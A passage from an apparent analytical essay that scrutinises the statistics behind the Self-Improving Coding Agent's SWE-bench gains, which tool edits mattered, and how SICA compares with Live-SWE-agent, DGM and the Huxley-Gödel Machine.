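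On the same reconstruction, the first jump came when iteration 3 wrote iterations 4, 5 and 6, each as a separate edit of its own code. They scored 38%, 30% and 37%, all well above iteration 3's 22%. Three different edits may each have helped a lot, but it seems at least as likely that iteration 3 was already better and scored low by chance. In that case, the first jump began one version earlier than the table suggests.

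### What 50 tasks can show

Suppose an agent would solve a fraction p of all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and someone tests it on n tasks drawn at random. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the two headline scores and the difference between them, this gives:

- 17%: √(0.17 × 0.83 / 50) = 0.053, or about 5 points
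- 53%: √(0.53 × 0.47 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 points
- Difference: √(0.053² + 0.071²) = 0.088, or about 9 points

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a range of about 19 to 53 points for the 36-point rise. An improvement of 19 points would be good and one of 53 would be exceptional, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

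This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate random samples. It also relies on the central limit theorem. The position paper mentioned earlier, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), argues that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually produces error bars that are far too small on small ones. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, changes the result only slightly here, giving an interval of about 17 to 51 points. The approximation is less accurate when a score is close to 0% or 100%, or when the sample is even smaller.

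The interval should also be a little wider because some tasks are related. The original benchmark draws its issues from 12 Python repositories, according to SWE-bench. If a new search tool suits the layout of one large project, SICA may gain on every task from that project, and ten such tasks are then weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones. Planning the precision of a test therefore involves counting its sources as well as its tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) covers this subject.

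### Luck on the same tasks

Every version of SICA attempted the same 50 tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would have raised all 16 scores, so it can't explain why the later ones are higher. Chance affects the comparison between versions through the attempts, because the same version can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this kind of luck in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), running each ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't help. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference then led to a different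 approach to the bug.

One of their agents solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. It therefore solved more than a third of the tasks on some attempts but not others.

The standard deviations in these tests were 0.7 to 1.8 points. On a set of 50 tasks, a tenth as many, the spread should be about √10, or 3.2, times as large, which is 2 to 6 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that such a spread isn't universal and that testers need to estimate their own. Nobody published repeat tests of a SICA version, so the estimate has to come from other agents.

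A second estimate comes from *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications. It compared two setups that differed only after a failed first attempt, so any difference in first-attempt results was noise. On the first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one setup and failed in the other. At that rate, about six of SICA's 50 tasks would change between two tests of the same version. Most of these changes would cancel out, and the spread of a single score would be about 3.5 points.

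A paired comparison uses the fact that the tasks are the same. It ignores the tasks that both versions solved or both failed, and counts only those that changed. The per-problem files described in the README on Ecosyste.ms are all it needs, but the paper contains only averages. The possible outcomes are easy to work out, though. If iteration 0 solved 8 tasks and iteration 14 solved 26 (ignoring half tasks for now), the result depends on how many tasks both of them solved:

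| Solved by both | Newly solved | Newly failed | 95% interval for the rise | Odds of a split this uneven by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 0 | 23 to 49 points | 1 in 130,000 |
| 4 | 22 | 4 | 19 to 53 points | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0 | 26 | 8 | 15 to 57 points | 1 in 340 |

The middle row is roughly what would result if the two sets of successes were unrelated, which is why its interval matches the earlier one. The top row fits better with an agent that keeps its abilities and adds new ones. The bottom row is implausible because iteration 14 would have to fail every task that the starting agent could do. Even in that case, luck in the attempts would poorly explain the rise. The per-task results could narrow the estimate of how much SICA improved on these 50 tasks, but they couldn't overturn the finding that it improved.

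### The best of 16 readings, from one run

Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates an agent's ability. If an agent solves 47.5% of the tasks on average, with a spread of 4 points from test to test, and is tested six times with no changes to its code, its best score will be about 5 points above the average, or close to 53%. Excluding iteration 13, the run's last six scores average exactly 47.5%, and the highest, from iteration 14, is 53%. So there is no good evidence that iteration 14 was better than iterations 9 to 12, let alone iteration 15.

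*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, shows how a best score can mislead. Two models had the same best single-run score, 0.80, but one varied so much between runs that its best score wasn't reproducible. On one task, an agent scored 0 of 28 points in one run and 19 in another.

For the same reason, a graph of the best score so far is a poor way to show progress. The line can never fall, and it would rise over 16 tests even if SICA never improved. For SICA's SWE-bench scores, the line would not show the drop at iteration 13.

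The same 50 tasks also counted toward the utility score used to choose the parent of each new version, and the agent could look up the problems it had done worst on before making an edit. A version could therefore have become better suited to these 50 tasks than to the other 450 in SWE-bench Verified. I don't expect this effect to be large, because the edits that Robeyns and colleagues list are all general, such as better file editing. However, the paper reports no scores on unseen SWE-bench tasks that would let us check.

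These calculations account only for luck in testing the 16 versions from one run. A second run might level off at 30% or go past 60%. Five runs would give a first idea of how much results vary between runs, and would cost about $35,000.

Running iterations 0 and 15 once each on all 500 tasks would be a much cheaper way to measure how much this particular run improved. The 1,000 attempts would cost about $2,000 at the run's average price per problem, or perhaps more, since SWE-bench tasks are probably more expensive than average. If the scores came out near 17% and 51%, the margin of error on the rise would shrink from about 17 points to between 5 and 6. Most of those tasks would also be new to SICA.

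### The fall at iteration 13

Iteration 12 scored 44% on the SWE-bench subset, iteration 13 scored 27%, and iteration 14 scored 53%. Based on the reconstructed utilities, iteration 12 wrote both later versions from its own code, so the recovery probably didn't come from repairing iteration 13, although that version stayed in the archive.

The edit, which shortened the record of changes that the model receives, probably made the agent worse. The 17-point drop equals eight or nine tasks. Both tests used the same tasks, and at the rate found in *WatchPoint*, only about six results would change between two tests of one version, counting changes in both directions. It would be very unusual for an unchanged agent to lose eight or nine more tasks than it gained. By the formula for separate samples, the drop is less than two standard errors and could be chance, but that formula doesn't account for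 the tasks being the same.

A slow day at the model provider could also have pushed attempts past the 300-second limit. The table of costs and times gives little support for this, because iteration 13 averaged 113 seconds per problem, less than most versions. Its other scores were only slightly low. Retesting iteration 13 would show whether the cause was a bad edit or a slow provider, but the paper doesn't report a retest.

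Iteration 8 also scored 27%, 10 points below its probable parent, iteration 6, though a drop of that size could be noise. In both cases the loop continued from an older version. This is a strength of keeping an archive, because a system that always built on its latest version would have had to find and undo the damage first.

### The missing half task

With 50 tasks and one pass or fail for each, every score has to be an even percentage. A score of 17% would require solving 8.5 tasks, and 53% would require solving 26.5. But nine of the 16 SWE-bench scores are odd percentages, as are six of the 16 LiveCodeBench scores, which also come from 50 problems.

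SWE-bench's leaderboard reports the percentage of tasks solved, and the benchmark doesn't count half tasks. On Princeton's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller set of the same tasks, the lower scores are 12%, 10%, 6%, 2% and 0%. These are all even numbers, as they would be if each score counted whole tasks out of 50.

Perhaps a few attempts crashed and weren't counted. Then 26 of 49 tasks would be 53%, 25 of 49 would be 51%, and 8 of 48 would be 17%. This explanation fits every score in the column, but it would fit almost any set of scores, because the number of missing tasks can change between versions.

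Averaging two attempts at each task would also produce odd-numbered percentages, but this is unlikely because the budget covers only a little over 200 attempts per version. Two attempts at each of the 100 problems in SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench combined would leave almost nothing for the two synthetic benchmarks. One attempt at about 50 problems on each of the four benchmarks would take about 200 attempts, which fits the budget.

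A third possibility is partial credit. SICA's utility formula halves the value of an attempt that times out, and if the published scores include a similar penalty, a bug fixed just before the cutoff would count as half a task. This is a guess, since the paper applies the penalty only to utility. It would matter more than the other two explanations, because the starting agent's 17% could then mean anything from 8 or 9 bugs fixed in time to 17 bugs (34% of the tasks) fixed by attempts that all timed out. Part of the later rise would then come from finishing sooner. Neither the paper nor the README gives the scoring rule, so the half tasks remain unexplained.

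The time limit affects the scores with or without such a penalty. Robeyns and colleagues say it may have lowered the early scores below what one would expect from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, especially on long tasks like those in SWE-bench. Such limits can matter a great deal. When the research group Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits of its SWE-bench evaluation in February 2026, scores improved significantly. It is therefore fair to compare SICA's 17% and 53% with each other, but not with scores from tests that allow an agent more time.

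### Which gains lasted

Averages over the three stretches of the run are a better guide to the other measures than their first and last values:

| Measure | Iteration 0 | Iteration 15 | Average, 0–3 | Average, 4–8 | Average, 9–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 17% | 51% | 17.5% | 33.0% | 44.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65% | 71% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 65.7% |
| File editing | 82% | 91% | 85.8% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
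| Code navigation | 35% | 40% | 32.8% | 32.2% | 39.4% |
| Cost per problem | $1.91 | $1.70 | $1.98 | $2.25 | $1.88 |
| Time per problem | 130 s | 115 s | 133 s | 136 s | 116 s |
| Tokens per problem | 0.24 million | 0.30 million | 0.26 million | 0.25 million | 0.27 million |

The SWE-bench gain is by far the largest, and most of it lasted. Six of the last seven versions scored 44% or more, which no version before iteration 9 had done.

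SICA's LiveCodeBench score rose by 6 points from the first version to the last, which is well within the noise. If the two scores are treated as separate samples of 50, the interval for the change runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 24. The score fell before it rose, and at iteration 13 it was still below the starting agent's. SICA may have become slightly better at contest problems, but this run doesn't provide enough evidence to tell.

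File editing improved early. The score reached 92% at iteration 2, fell back to 82% at iteration 3, and never went below 86% after that. A gain of 4 or 5 points seems to have lasted. There was little room for more, and the score peaked at 96% as early as iteration 6. Robeyns and colleagues don't give the number of problems in this benchmark or the spread of their scores, so readers can't calculate a proper interval.

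Code navigation appears to have improved by a small but lasting 7 points or so from iteration 9 on. The score never exceeded 35% in the first nine versions, while six of the last seven scored between 38% and 43%. The exception was iteration 14, which scored 34% despite having the best SWE-bench score of the run. Comparing levels across versions matters here because the first and last scores, 35% and 40%, are too close together to mean much.

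The time per problem also fell, and every version from iteration 9 on was faster than the starting agent, though iteration 11 was faster by less than a second. The drop in cost was less consistent. Iteration 15 was 21 cents cheaper per problem than iteration 0, but iterations 9, 11 and 14 were all more expensive, and the middle iterations were the most expensive.

Token use rose by a quarter between the first and last versions, although the averages hardly changed. Iteration 15 used more tokens but cost less. The likely reason is that the later agent read more and wrote less, since providers charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. Better caching isn't enough to explain the lower cost, because the number of uncached tokens also rose, from about 162,000 to 191,000 per problem.

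## Separating better tools from better reasoning

Most of the changes SICA made to itself in the main run were to its tools. Robeyns and colleagues list one change for each iteration from 1 to 14, and none for iteration 15. Eight of the 14 changes affect file editing. Four help the agent find or summarize code, one changes how the main agent hands out editing tasks, and one simplifies some tests.

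None of these changes adds a method of reasoning, such as drafting several fixes and comparing them, or looking for evidence against the first diagnosis. The change to the main agent comes closest, but it only detects that a task is a file edit and routes it accordingly. SICA built editing and navigation tools in the main run, but not the advanced reasoning structures that the README on Ecosyste.ms also lists as missing from the starting agent.

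The table lists each change with its effect on the SWE-bench score. The parent is the version SICA was probably editing, based on the approximate utilities calculated earlier.

| Iteration | Change | Kind | Probable parent | SWE-bench subset, parent → new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smart editor that picks an editing method | Editing | 0 | 17% → 14% |
| 2 | Quicker tool for overwriting whole files | Editing | 1 | 14% → 17% |
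| 3 | More diff-based methods in the smart editor | Editing | 1 | 14% → 22% |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff checker | Tests | 3 | 22% → 38% |
| 5 | Tool that extracts and summarizes relevant code | Search | 3 | 22% → 30% |
| 6 | Input normalizer for the smart editor | Editing | 3 | 22% → 37% |
| 7 | Tracking of file states to verify edits | Editing | 6 | 37% → 33% |
| 8 | Shorter diffs in the model's context | Editing | 6 | 37% → 27% |
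| 9 | AST symbol locator | Search | 6 | 37% → 47% |
| 10 | Detection and routing of file-editing tasks | Routing | 9 | 47% → 46% |
| 11 | Special handling of files over 100 KB | Editing | 10 | 46% → 44% |
| 12 | Hybrid symbol locator | Search | 10 | 46% → 44% |
| 13 | Diffs shortened according to context | Editing | 12 | 44% → 27% |
| 14 | Faster parsing in the hybrid locator | Search | 12 | 44% → 53% |

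Iteration 15 probably contains only six of these changes, because SICA never built on the versions that introduced the other eight. The six are the smart editor, its extra diff methods, the input normalizer, the routing change and the two symbol locators. Editing tools make up half of these six, compared with more than half of all fourteen changes.

### How the main tools work

The smart editor fixes the most obvious weakness of the starting agent, which could only replace whole files. Suppose the leap-year bug from earlier is in a 600-line file. A diff that fixes it needs only a few lines:

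```
 def days_in_february(year):
-    return 28
+    return 29 if is_leap(year) else 28
```

The diff is perhaps 60 tokens, including the tags around the tool call. Overwriting the file takes about 6,000 tokens, at ten tokens a line. If the model writes 60 tokens a second, the diff takes one second and the overwrite takes 100. At $15 per million output tokens, the diff costs less than a tenth of a cent and the overwrite costs nine cents.

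Overwriting a file uses fewer tokens than a diff once more than about half of the file changes, because a diff contains both the old and the new version of each changed line. A diff can also fail if the old lines don't match the file exactly, for instance because the model wrote spaces where the file has tabs. Naming a range, such as lines 212 to 214, and supplying the replacement avoids copying the old text, but it replaces the wrong lines if an earlier edit has shifted the line numbers. According to Robeyns and colleagues, SICA's editing tools use both diffs and ranges, and the smart editor picks a method based on the edit. The input normalizer, which SICA added to make edits more reliable, presumably fixes small errors in the model's request before the editor acts on it.

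The symbol locator finds where a project defines a named item, such as a function. It uses an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents each function, class and assignment in a program as a separate node with its own position in the file. A text search for `parse_date` might return 40 lines, most of them calls, imports and comments. The locator instead parses the Python files and looks for the node that defines `parse_date`.

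The starting agent could already search for `def parse_date` from the command line. With the locator, the agent doesn't have to sort through the results, and it can also find definitions that this search would miss, such as `parse_date = make_parser("date")`. But the locator works only on Python, and Robeyns and colleagues note that SICA may have exploited the fact that their benchmarks were mostly in Python.

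Parsing every file in a large project to find one name is slow, so the hybrid locator first searches for the name with ripgrep, a fast text-search program. If only 12 of 2,000 files contain the name, the locator parses those 12 and checks which one has the definition. The version from iteration 14 parses only the relevant parts of each file. That should be faster still, but the locator may miss a definition if it picks the wrong part.

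### Matching changes to scores

The AST locator seems to have the clearest effect, but the gain is small enough that it could be mostly luck. SICA added the locator at iteration 9, which scored 47% on SWE-bench, up from 27% at iteration 8. However, iteration 9 was probably an edit of iteration 6, which scored 37%, so the gain is probably 10 points instead of 20.

The code-navigation scores are better evidence that the locator worked, because a tool for finding definitions should help most on that benchmark. They rose from 31% at iteration 6 to 40% at iteration 9 and mostly stayed near that level. Robeyns and colleagues think the locator helped with other tasks too, which is plausible because an agent has to find faulty code before it can fix it. But iteration 14 scored only 34% on navigation, perhaps because of its narrower parsing, and still had the best SWE-bench score of the run. If the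 locator had caused most of the SWE-bench gain, a version that was worse at finding definitions should have scored lower on SWE-bench too.

Iteration 4's gain is harder to explain. Its score rose from 22% to 38%, the third-largest jump between consecutive versions, but the listed change only simplified tests of SICA's own code, which shouldn't help it fix a bug in someone else's project. If that description is complete, iteration 4 was effectively a second run of iteration 3, and the same agent solved eight more tasks. Based on the random variation measured in other agents, two runs of one version should usually score within about 10 points of each other, but these differ by 16.

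So either SICA's scores vary more than those of other agents, or the edit did more than its description indicates. The second explanation has some support, because the average cost per problem rose from $1.84 to $2.70 and the LiveCodeBench score fell by 10 points, which would be odd if the agent had stayed the same. Both explanations make it harder to credit individual tools. If the scores vary that much, the AST locator's 10-point gain could easily be luck, and if the descriptions are incomplete, an unlisted change could have caused it.

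Along the line of versions from iteration 0 to iteration 14, the score differences add up to +20 points for the editing changes, +17 for the search changes and −1 for the routing change, a total of 36. These sums don't measure how much each kind of change contributed, because they include random variation from every test and depend on the order in which SICA made the changes. For example, a search tool may be of little use to an agent that runs out of time while overwriting a file, and of much more use once the agent can edit quickly.

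A removal experiment would answer the question more directly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* defines the contribution of a skill k, meaning a stored procedure that an agent can reuse, as the score lost when it is removed. The same definition works for a tool:

γ(k) = G(K) − G(K without k)

Here K is the agent's whole collection of tools, and G is its average score on a set of tasks with everything else held fixed. To measure the AST locator's contribution, a tester would run a late version of SICA several times with it and several times without it. The tester would also need to test removing both locators together. Each can do most of what the other does, so removing only one might not lower the score even if the agent badly needs at least one of them.

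Robeyns and colleagues report no experiments that remove individual tools. Running iteration 15 on the same 50 tasks, five times with its symbol locators and five times without them, would cost about $850 at its average cost per problem. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the 36-point gain came from any one tool.

### The two handicaps at the start

The starting agent had no partial-edit tool and a 300-second limit, and each handicap made the other worse. If an agent needs 340 seconds to fix a bug, including 100 seconds to overwrite a 600-line file, it runs out of time and probably gets no credit. With a partial-edit tool, it can make the same fix in about 240 seconds and pass, without understanding the bug any better.

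Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper to run, and that ordinary SWE-bench scores reflect these features less. Most evaluations give even a slow agent enough time to finish, so a faster editor adds fewer points.

The published times don't confirm this explanation. The average time per problem was 127 seconds at iteration 3 and between 134 and 148 seconds at iterations 4 to 6, when the SWE-bench score first jumped. It didn't drop clearly until iteration 10. These averages cover all four benchmarks, so the SWE-bench attempts may have become faster while the others slowed down. The starting agent averaged 130 seconds, and every one of its SWE-bench attempts could have run to the time limit if the benchmarks had equal numbers of problems and the other three averaged about 74 seconds. Separate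 times for each benchmark would show whether the SWE-bench attempts became faster.

Adding a partial-edit tool wasn't enough on its own either. SICA added the smart editor at iteration 1, but its SWE-bench score was still only 22% at iteration 3. The model may have kept using the old overwrite tool, or the new editor may have failed too often before SICA added the input normalizer. Running the starting agent with and without a good edit tool, and with and without the time limit, would show how much each affects the score.

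### A hand-built scaffold for the same model

Anthropic had already tested the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in its own simple scaffold, which consisted of a prompt, a command-line tool and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model scored 49% on the full set of 500 tasks, compared with 17% for SICA's starting agent on a subset of 50.

Anthropic's engineers tested those two tools on many kinds of task, looked for ways the model could misuse them, and rewrote the descriptions and code to prevent the mistakes. For example, the model sometimes gave the wrong relative path to a file after moving to another directory, so the engineers made the edit tool require the full path. This is much like SICA adding an input normalizer to its editor, except that here people found the problem and chose the solution.

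Anthropic's and SICA's scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic let each attempt continue until the model decided it was finished or had used up its 200,000-token context. Some attempts took more than 100 turns, and many would presumably have exceeded SICA's five-minute limit. But SICA had help from o3-mini, while Anthropic's agent used only Claude. SICA's best score was also the highest of 16 scores, from versions selected partly on the same tasks.

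The task samples differ too. With no change in ability, Anthropic's agent could easily score anywhere from 35% to 63% on a random set of 50 tasks. SICA's later versions typically scored around 45%, well within that range, so the two results can't show whether SICA ended up better or worse than a good hand-built agent.

They do show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could score far above 17% with two well-made tools and enough time. Much of SICA's improvement therefore probably came from making up for a weak start. That is still useful, because the agent found and built the missing tools itself and reached this level with far less time per task. But it is weaker evidence that self-editing can get more from a model than a careful engineer would.

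Partial edits have since become standard in coding agents. Epoch AI's usual scaffold for SWE-bench is a simple loop with a command line and an Anthropic-style text editor. If an experiment started from that scaffold, the agent would already have partial edits and so would have one fewer obvious improvement to make.

### A separate run on mathematics and science

SICA can also add reasoning components when the benchmarks require them. Robeyns and colleagues ran a second experiment with AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult graduate-level science questions). Both benchmarks have short answers and no code base to search or edit, so better file tools should help little.

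In this run, SICA instead added a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist, an independent checker for mathematics, another component to cross-check answers, and a procedure for systematic mathematical reasoning. SICA could therefore propose such ideas. It may not have done so in the main run because half of the benchmarks there directly tested file editing and code navigation.

The new components brought little improvement on AIME and GPQA Diamond. At its "high" reasoning-effort setting, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, an average of 83%. SICA, which used o3-mini in its reasoning sub-agent, averaged 76% across the two benchmarks, about 7 points lower than o3-mini alone.

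Robeyns and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strength of the model. o3-mini already does well on these questions, so the scaffold can add little. In many of the logged attempts, the main agent simply passed the question to the reasoning sub-agent and made little use of its other parts. The researchers also suspect that some additions did harm, because o3-mini was trained to work through a problem at length and a crude scaffold that imposes its own reasoning steps may interrupt that process.

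A strong model can explain why there was little room above 83%, but not why SICA stayed below it. A very simple agent that passed every question to o3-mini and copied its answer should have scored about 83% if it used the same "high" setting, but SICA apparently didn't find that solution. Some of the shortfall may have come from Claude answering questions itself, from errors in passing text between agents, or from a lower reasoning setting. Whether the new components interrupted o3-mini is also untested, because Robeyns and colleagues didn't report removing them one at a time.

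The result also provides little evidence about weaker models. In the experiments described earlier, Hu and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-3.5's score on mathematics questions by using a better scaffold. Unlike o3-mini, GPT-3.5 was not trained in long reasoning, so a scaffold could help it more. Running SICA on AIME with Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone would be a fairer test of whether SICA's edits can improve reasoning.

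The two runs suggest that SICA gained more from better tools than from better reasoning. The small change on LiveCodeBench also suggests this, though its margin of error is wide enough that reasoning could have improved moderately. Robeyns and colleagues reach a similar view, that scaffolds help most on long tasks where the model benefits from structure and guidance.

### Tools written during a task

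The later paper *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much new tools add when the starting agent is stronger. Its agent writes tools while it is fixing a bug. It starts as mini-SWE-agent, the simple loop with only a command line. Its prompt explains how to create a tool, which can be any script that runs in the test environment. After each step, the scaffold prompts the model to reflect on its work and decide whether a new or revised tool would help.

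With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent solved 75.4% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 70.6% for mini-SWE-agent. The average cost per task was 68 cents instead of 56. Three other models gained between 3.2 and 3.4 points. Xia and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier results instead of running both agents side by side, so some of the difference could come from changed test conditions. But all four models improved, and a gain of 4.8 points is larger than the usual variation between full runs, so the tools probably helped a little.

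Many of Live-SWE-agent's tools resemble SICA's. One edits part of a file and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. Another searches code, skips irrelevant folders and returns at most 20 matches, which keeps the model's context short. A third finds definitions in programs written in Go, much as SICA's locator does for Python. Others suit a single job, such as a script that displays library catalog records in a readable form. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that Live-SWE-agent reuses its tools mainly within the same task, so these results don't show tools accumulating from one version of the agent to the next, as SICA's tools do.

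Live-SWE-agent's gain from its tools was much smaller than SICA's, partly because its stronger starting agent had less room to improve. But the gain was also smaller as a share of the tasks that the starting agent failed, at about 16% compared with 43% for SICA's headline gain. This fits the idea that SICA's starting agent failed many tasks because of problems that a better tool or a little more speed could fix.

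Xia and colleagues also ran the kind of removal experiment that SICA lacks, on a random 50 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet:

| Version | Tasks solved | Tools created per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool creation | 62% | 0 |
| Tool creation, but no reflection message | 64% | 2.92 |
| Tool creation and reflection message | 76% | 3.28 |

Tool creation without the reflection message added only one solved task. With the message, the model created only slightly more tools per task but solved six more tasks. Xia and colleagues think the message reminds the model to design tools that suit the particular bug. But it also makes the model stop and review its work, which could help even if it wrote no tools. The experiment didn't include a version with a reflection message and no tool creation, which would have separated the two effects. Some of the apparent benefit of tools might therefore come from better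 reasoning.

The experiment also shows that gains on a small sample can be misleading. The full system gained 14 points on these 50 tasks but only 4.8 on all 500. SICA's 36-point rise is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a difference of 10 or 15 points between two of its versions could shrink just as much on the full benchmark.

Letting a model write its own tools doesn't always help. When Xia and colleagues let the small model GPT-5-Nano create tools, its score on the same 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14%, because it often got stuck in a loop. A weak model may therefore need tools that someone else has already built and tested.

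Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* suggests that elaborate tools add little once an agent has the basic ones. Verdent removed all the advanced tools from its coding agent, leaving only a command line and simple tools to read, write and edit files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent's score changed very little. Verdent was testing its own product, but the result does not favor its advanced tools. The company thinks the benchmark may underestimate their value in real software work.

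SICA's later editing changes fit this pattern. After iteration 6, it made four more changes to file editing, and all four versions scored lower on SWE-bench than their probable parents. Some of this drop is expected, since SICA tended to choose parents whose test scores were high partly by luck. Still, there is no sign that refining the editor kept helping once SICA had a working one.

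## Repeating the test with other models and tasks

There seems to be no published repeat of SICA's main experiment. The closest is a comparison in the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* paper, in which Wang and colleagues tested SICA against the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). All three methods edit an agent's code, test the new version and store it in an archive. They differ mainly in how they choose the version to edit next and how many tests they spend on each one. (Roesner and Kohno also ran SICA, but for a study of security.)

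All three methods began with the same agent, a single loop with one tool for editing files and another for shell commands. Each run of the agent could last up to an hour, compared with five minutes per problem in SICA's own experiment. In the first test, GPT-5 edited the agent's code, and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the second, a large Qwen3-Coder model edited the code, and a small one attempted Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages. Each method was limited to 800 task attempts per benchmark.

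| | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% (24 tasks) | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% (30 tasks) | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% (32 tasks) | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% (34 tasks) | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA came last on both benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified it solved only two and four fewer tasks than the other two methods. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 exercises, of which SICA solved 15, DGM 16 and HGM 18. Wang and colleagues give one score per method and don't report how much scores vary between runs. By the formula used earlier, the difference between two scores near 50% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, so luck could easily explain the gaps of 3 and 7 points on SWE-bench Verified.

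SICA's own gain is also uncertain. It solved six more of the 60 tasks, a rise of 10 percentage points with an interval from about −8 to 28. Its 50% score is also the highest among several versions. By the earlier estimate, luck alone could put the best of six scores about 5 points above an agent's average, which is half the gain.

The SWE-bench run also broke down after 360 of the 800 attempts, when SICA's edits kept failing because the text sent to the model exceeded its context limit. SICA tests every version on all the tasks, so 360 attempts cover six versions, probably the initial agent and five edits. A complete run would have tested about seven more.

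### SICA's rule in DGM's code

The comparison almost certainly didn't run SICA's own agent. Wang and colleagues based their experiments on DGM's released code, and their appendix lists only small changes to the initial agent, such as a timeout option. They describe SICA as three rules: alternate between editing and testing, always edit the best version so far, with the whole history available, and test each new version on every task. Their description doesn't include SICA's coordinator, sub-agents or overseer.

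Wang and colleagues also used a simpler selection rule. They ranked versions only by the share of tasks solved, while SICA's utility formula also counts cost and time. In SICA's main run, the simpler rule would have picked iteration 14 instead of iteration 12 to write iteration 15.

The result therefore can't confirm or refute the rise from 17% to 53%, which came from a different agent with different models and a much shorter time limit. The context errors may not be typical of SICA either. SICA's sub-agents keep most of the old logs out of the main agent's context, but a single-loop agent reading the same history has no sub-agents to do this. That difference is a plausible cause of the errors, though Wang and colleagues don't identify a cause.

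The comparison does test the basic loop of always editing the top scorer. With newer models and plenty of time, the loop still seems to have helped, but much less than in SICA's experiment. The SWE-bench gain equals about 17% of the tasks the initial agent failed. That share is close to Live-SWE-agent's and far below the 43% for SICA's headline gain, as one would expect if much of SICA's gain came from fixing a weak initial agent.

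### Whether high scorers have the best descendants

The main finding of the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* paper is that an agent's own score is a limited guide to which version to edit. Wang and colleagues compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants, the versions that came from it directly or through other versions. Under SICA's rule, the correlation was 0.444 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.274 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. An agent's own score therefore accounted for only about 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score on SWE-bench Verified and 8% on Polyglot.

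A small example shows how this could hurt SICA. Suppose version A solves 30 of 60 tasks because its prompt happens to suit a few of them. Version B solves 28. It has a new tool for running a project's tests, which wastes time on some tasks but helps it catch mistakes when it edits its own code. If each version had two chances to extend its line, the scores might be:

| | Line from A | Line from B |
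|---|---|---|
| First version | 30 | 28 |
| After one edit | 29 | 34 |
| After two edits | 30 | 37 |

SICA edits A, gets a child that solves 29 tasks, and goes back to A. A always has a higher score than B, so SICA never edits B and doesn't find the better line of agents that starts there.

HGM judges an agent by the pooled results of its whole line:

estimate = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / all their attempts

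It then uses a standard method called Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each line from the range that fits the line's results so far, and edits the agent with the highest draw. If A had 30 successes out of 60 and B had 28, B would get the higher draw about 36% of the time early in the search. Once B's first child solved 34 tasks, B's line would have 62 successes out of 120, compared with 59 for A's line, and B would become the more likely choice.

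Wang and colleagues found higher correlations for the pooled estimate, 0.778 and 0.626 when they weighted agents by their number of tests. To avoid circularity, they left out the agent's own results and the branch with its best descendant. Pooling also averages out some of the luck in each score.

The low correlations for SICA's rule are weaker evidence than they look. Only six versions were tested on SWE-bench Verified, and at most five of them had descendants. A correlation of 0.444 across five agents is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.95. Noise in the scores also lowers the measured correlation, even if coding skill and editing skill are correlated. And the initial agent is the ancestor of every later version, so it shares credit for the best one no matter how low its own score is.

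SICA's original run can't answer this question. In the reconstruction from approximate utilities, all seven versions that made edits were ancestors of iteration 14. They therefore all have the same best descendant on SWE-bench, with a score of 53%, and without variation in that score, no correlation can be calculated. Because SICA always chose the top-scoring version to make the next edit, there is almost no data on what its other versions could have produced.

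*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), a later study, used more runs, 12 per method, and scored the final agents on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing or guiding the edits. One method, like SICA, favored edits proposed by the parent with the highest score. HGM's selection rule scored 0.9 to 3.6 points higher than that method in all four combinations of model and benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, for example, the initial agent averaged 57.4%, the parent-score method 60.4% and HGM's rule 64.0%.

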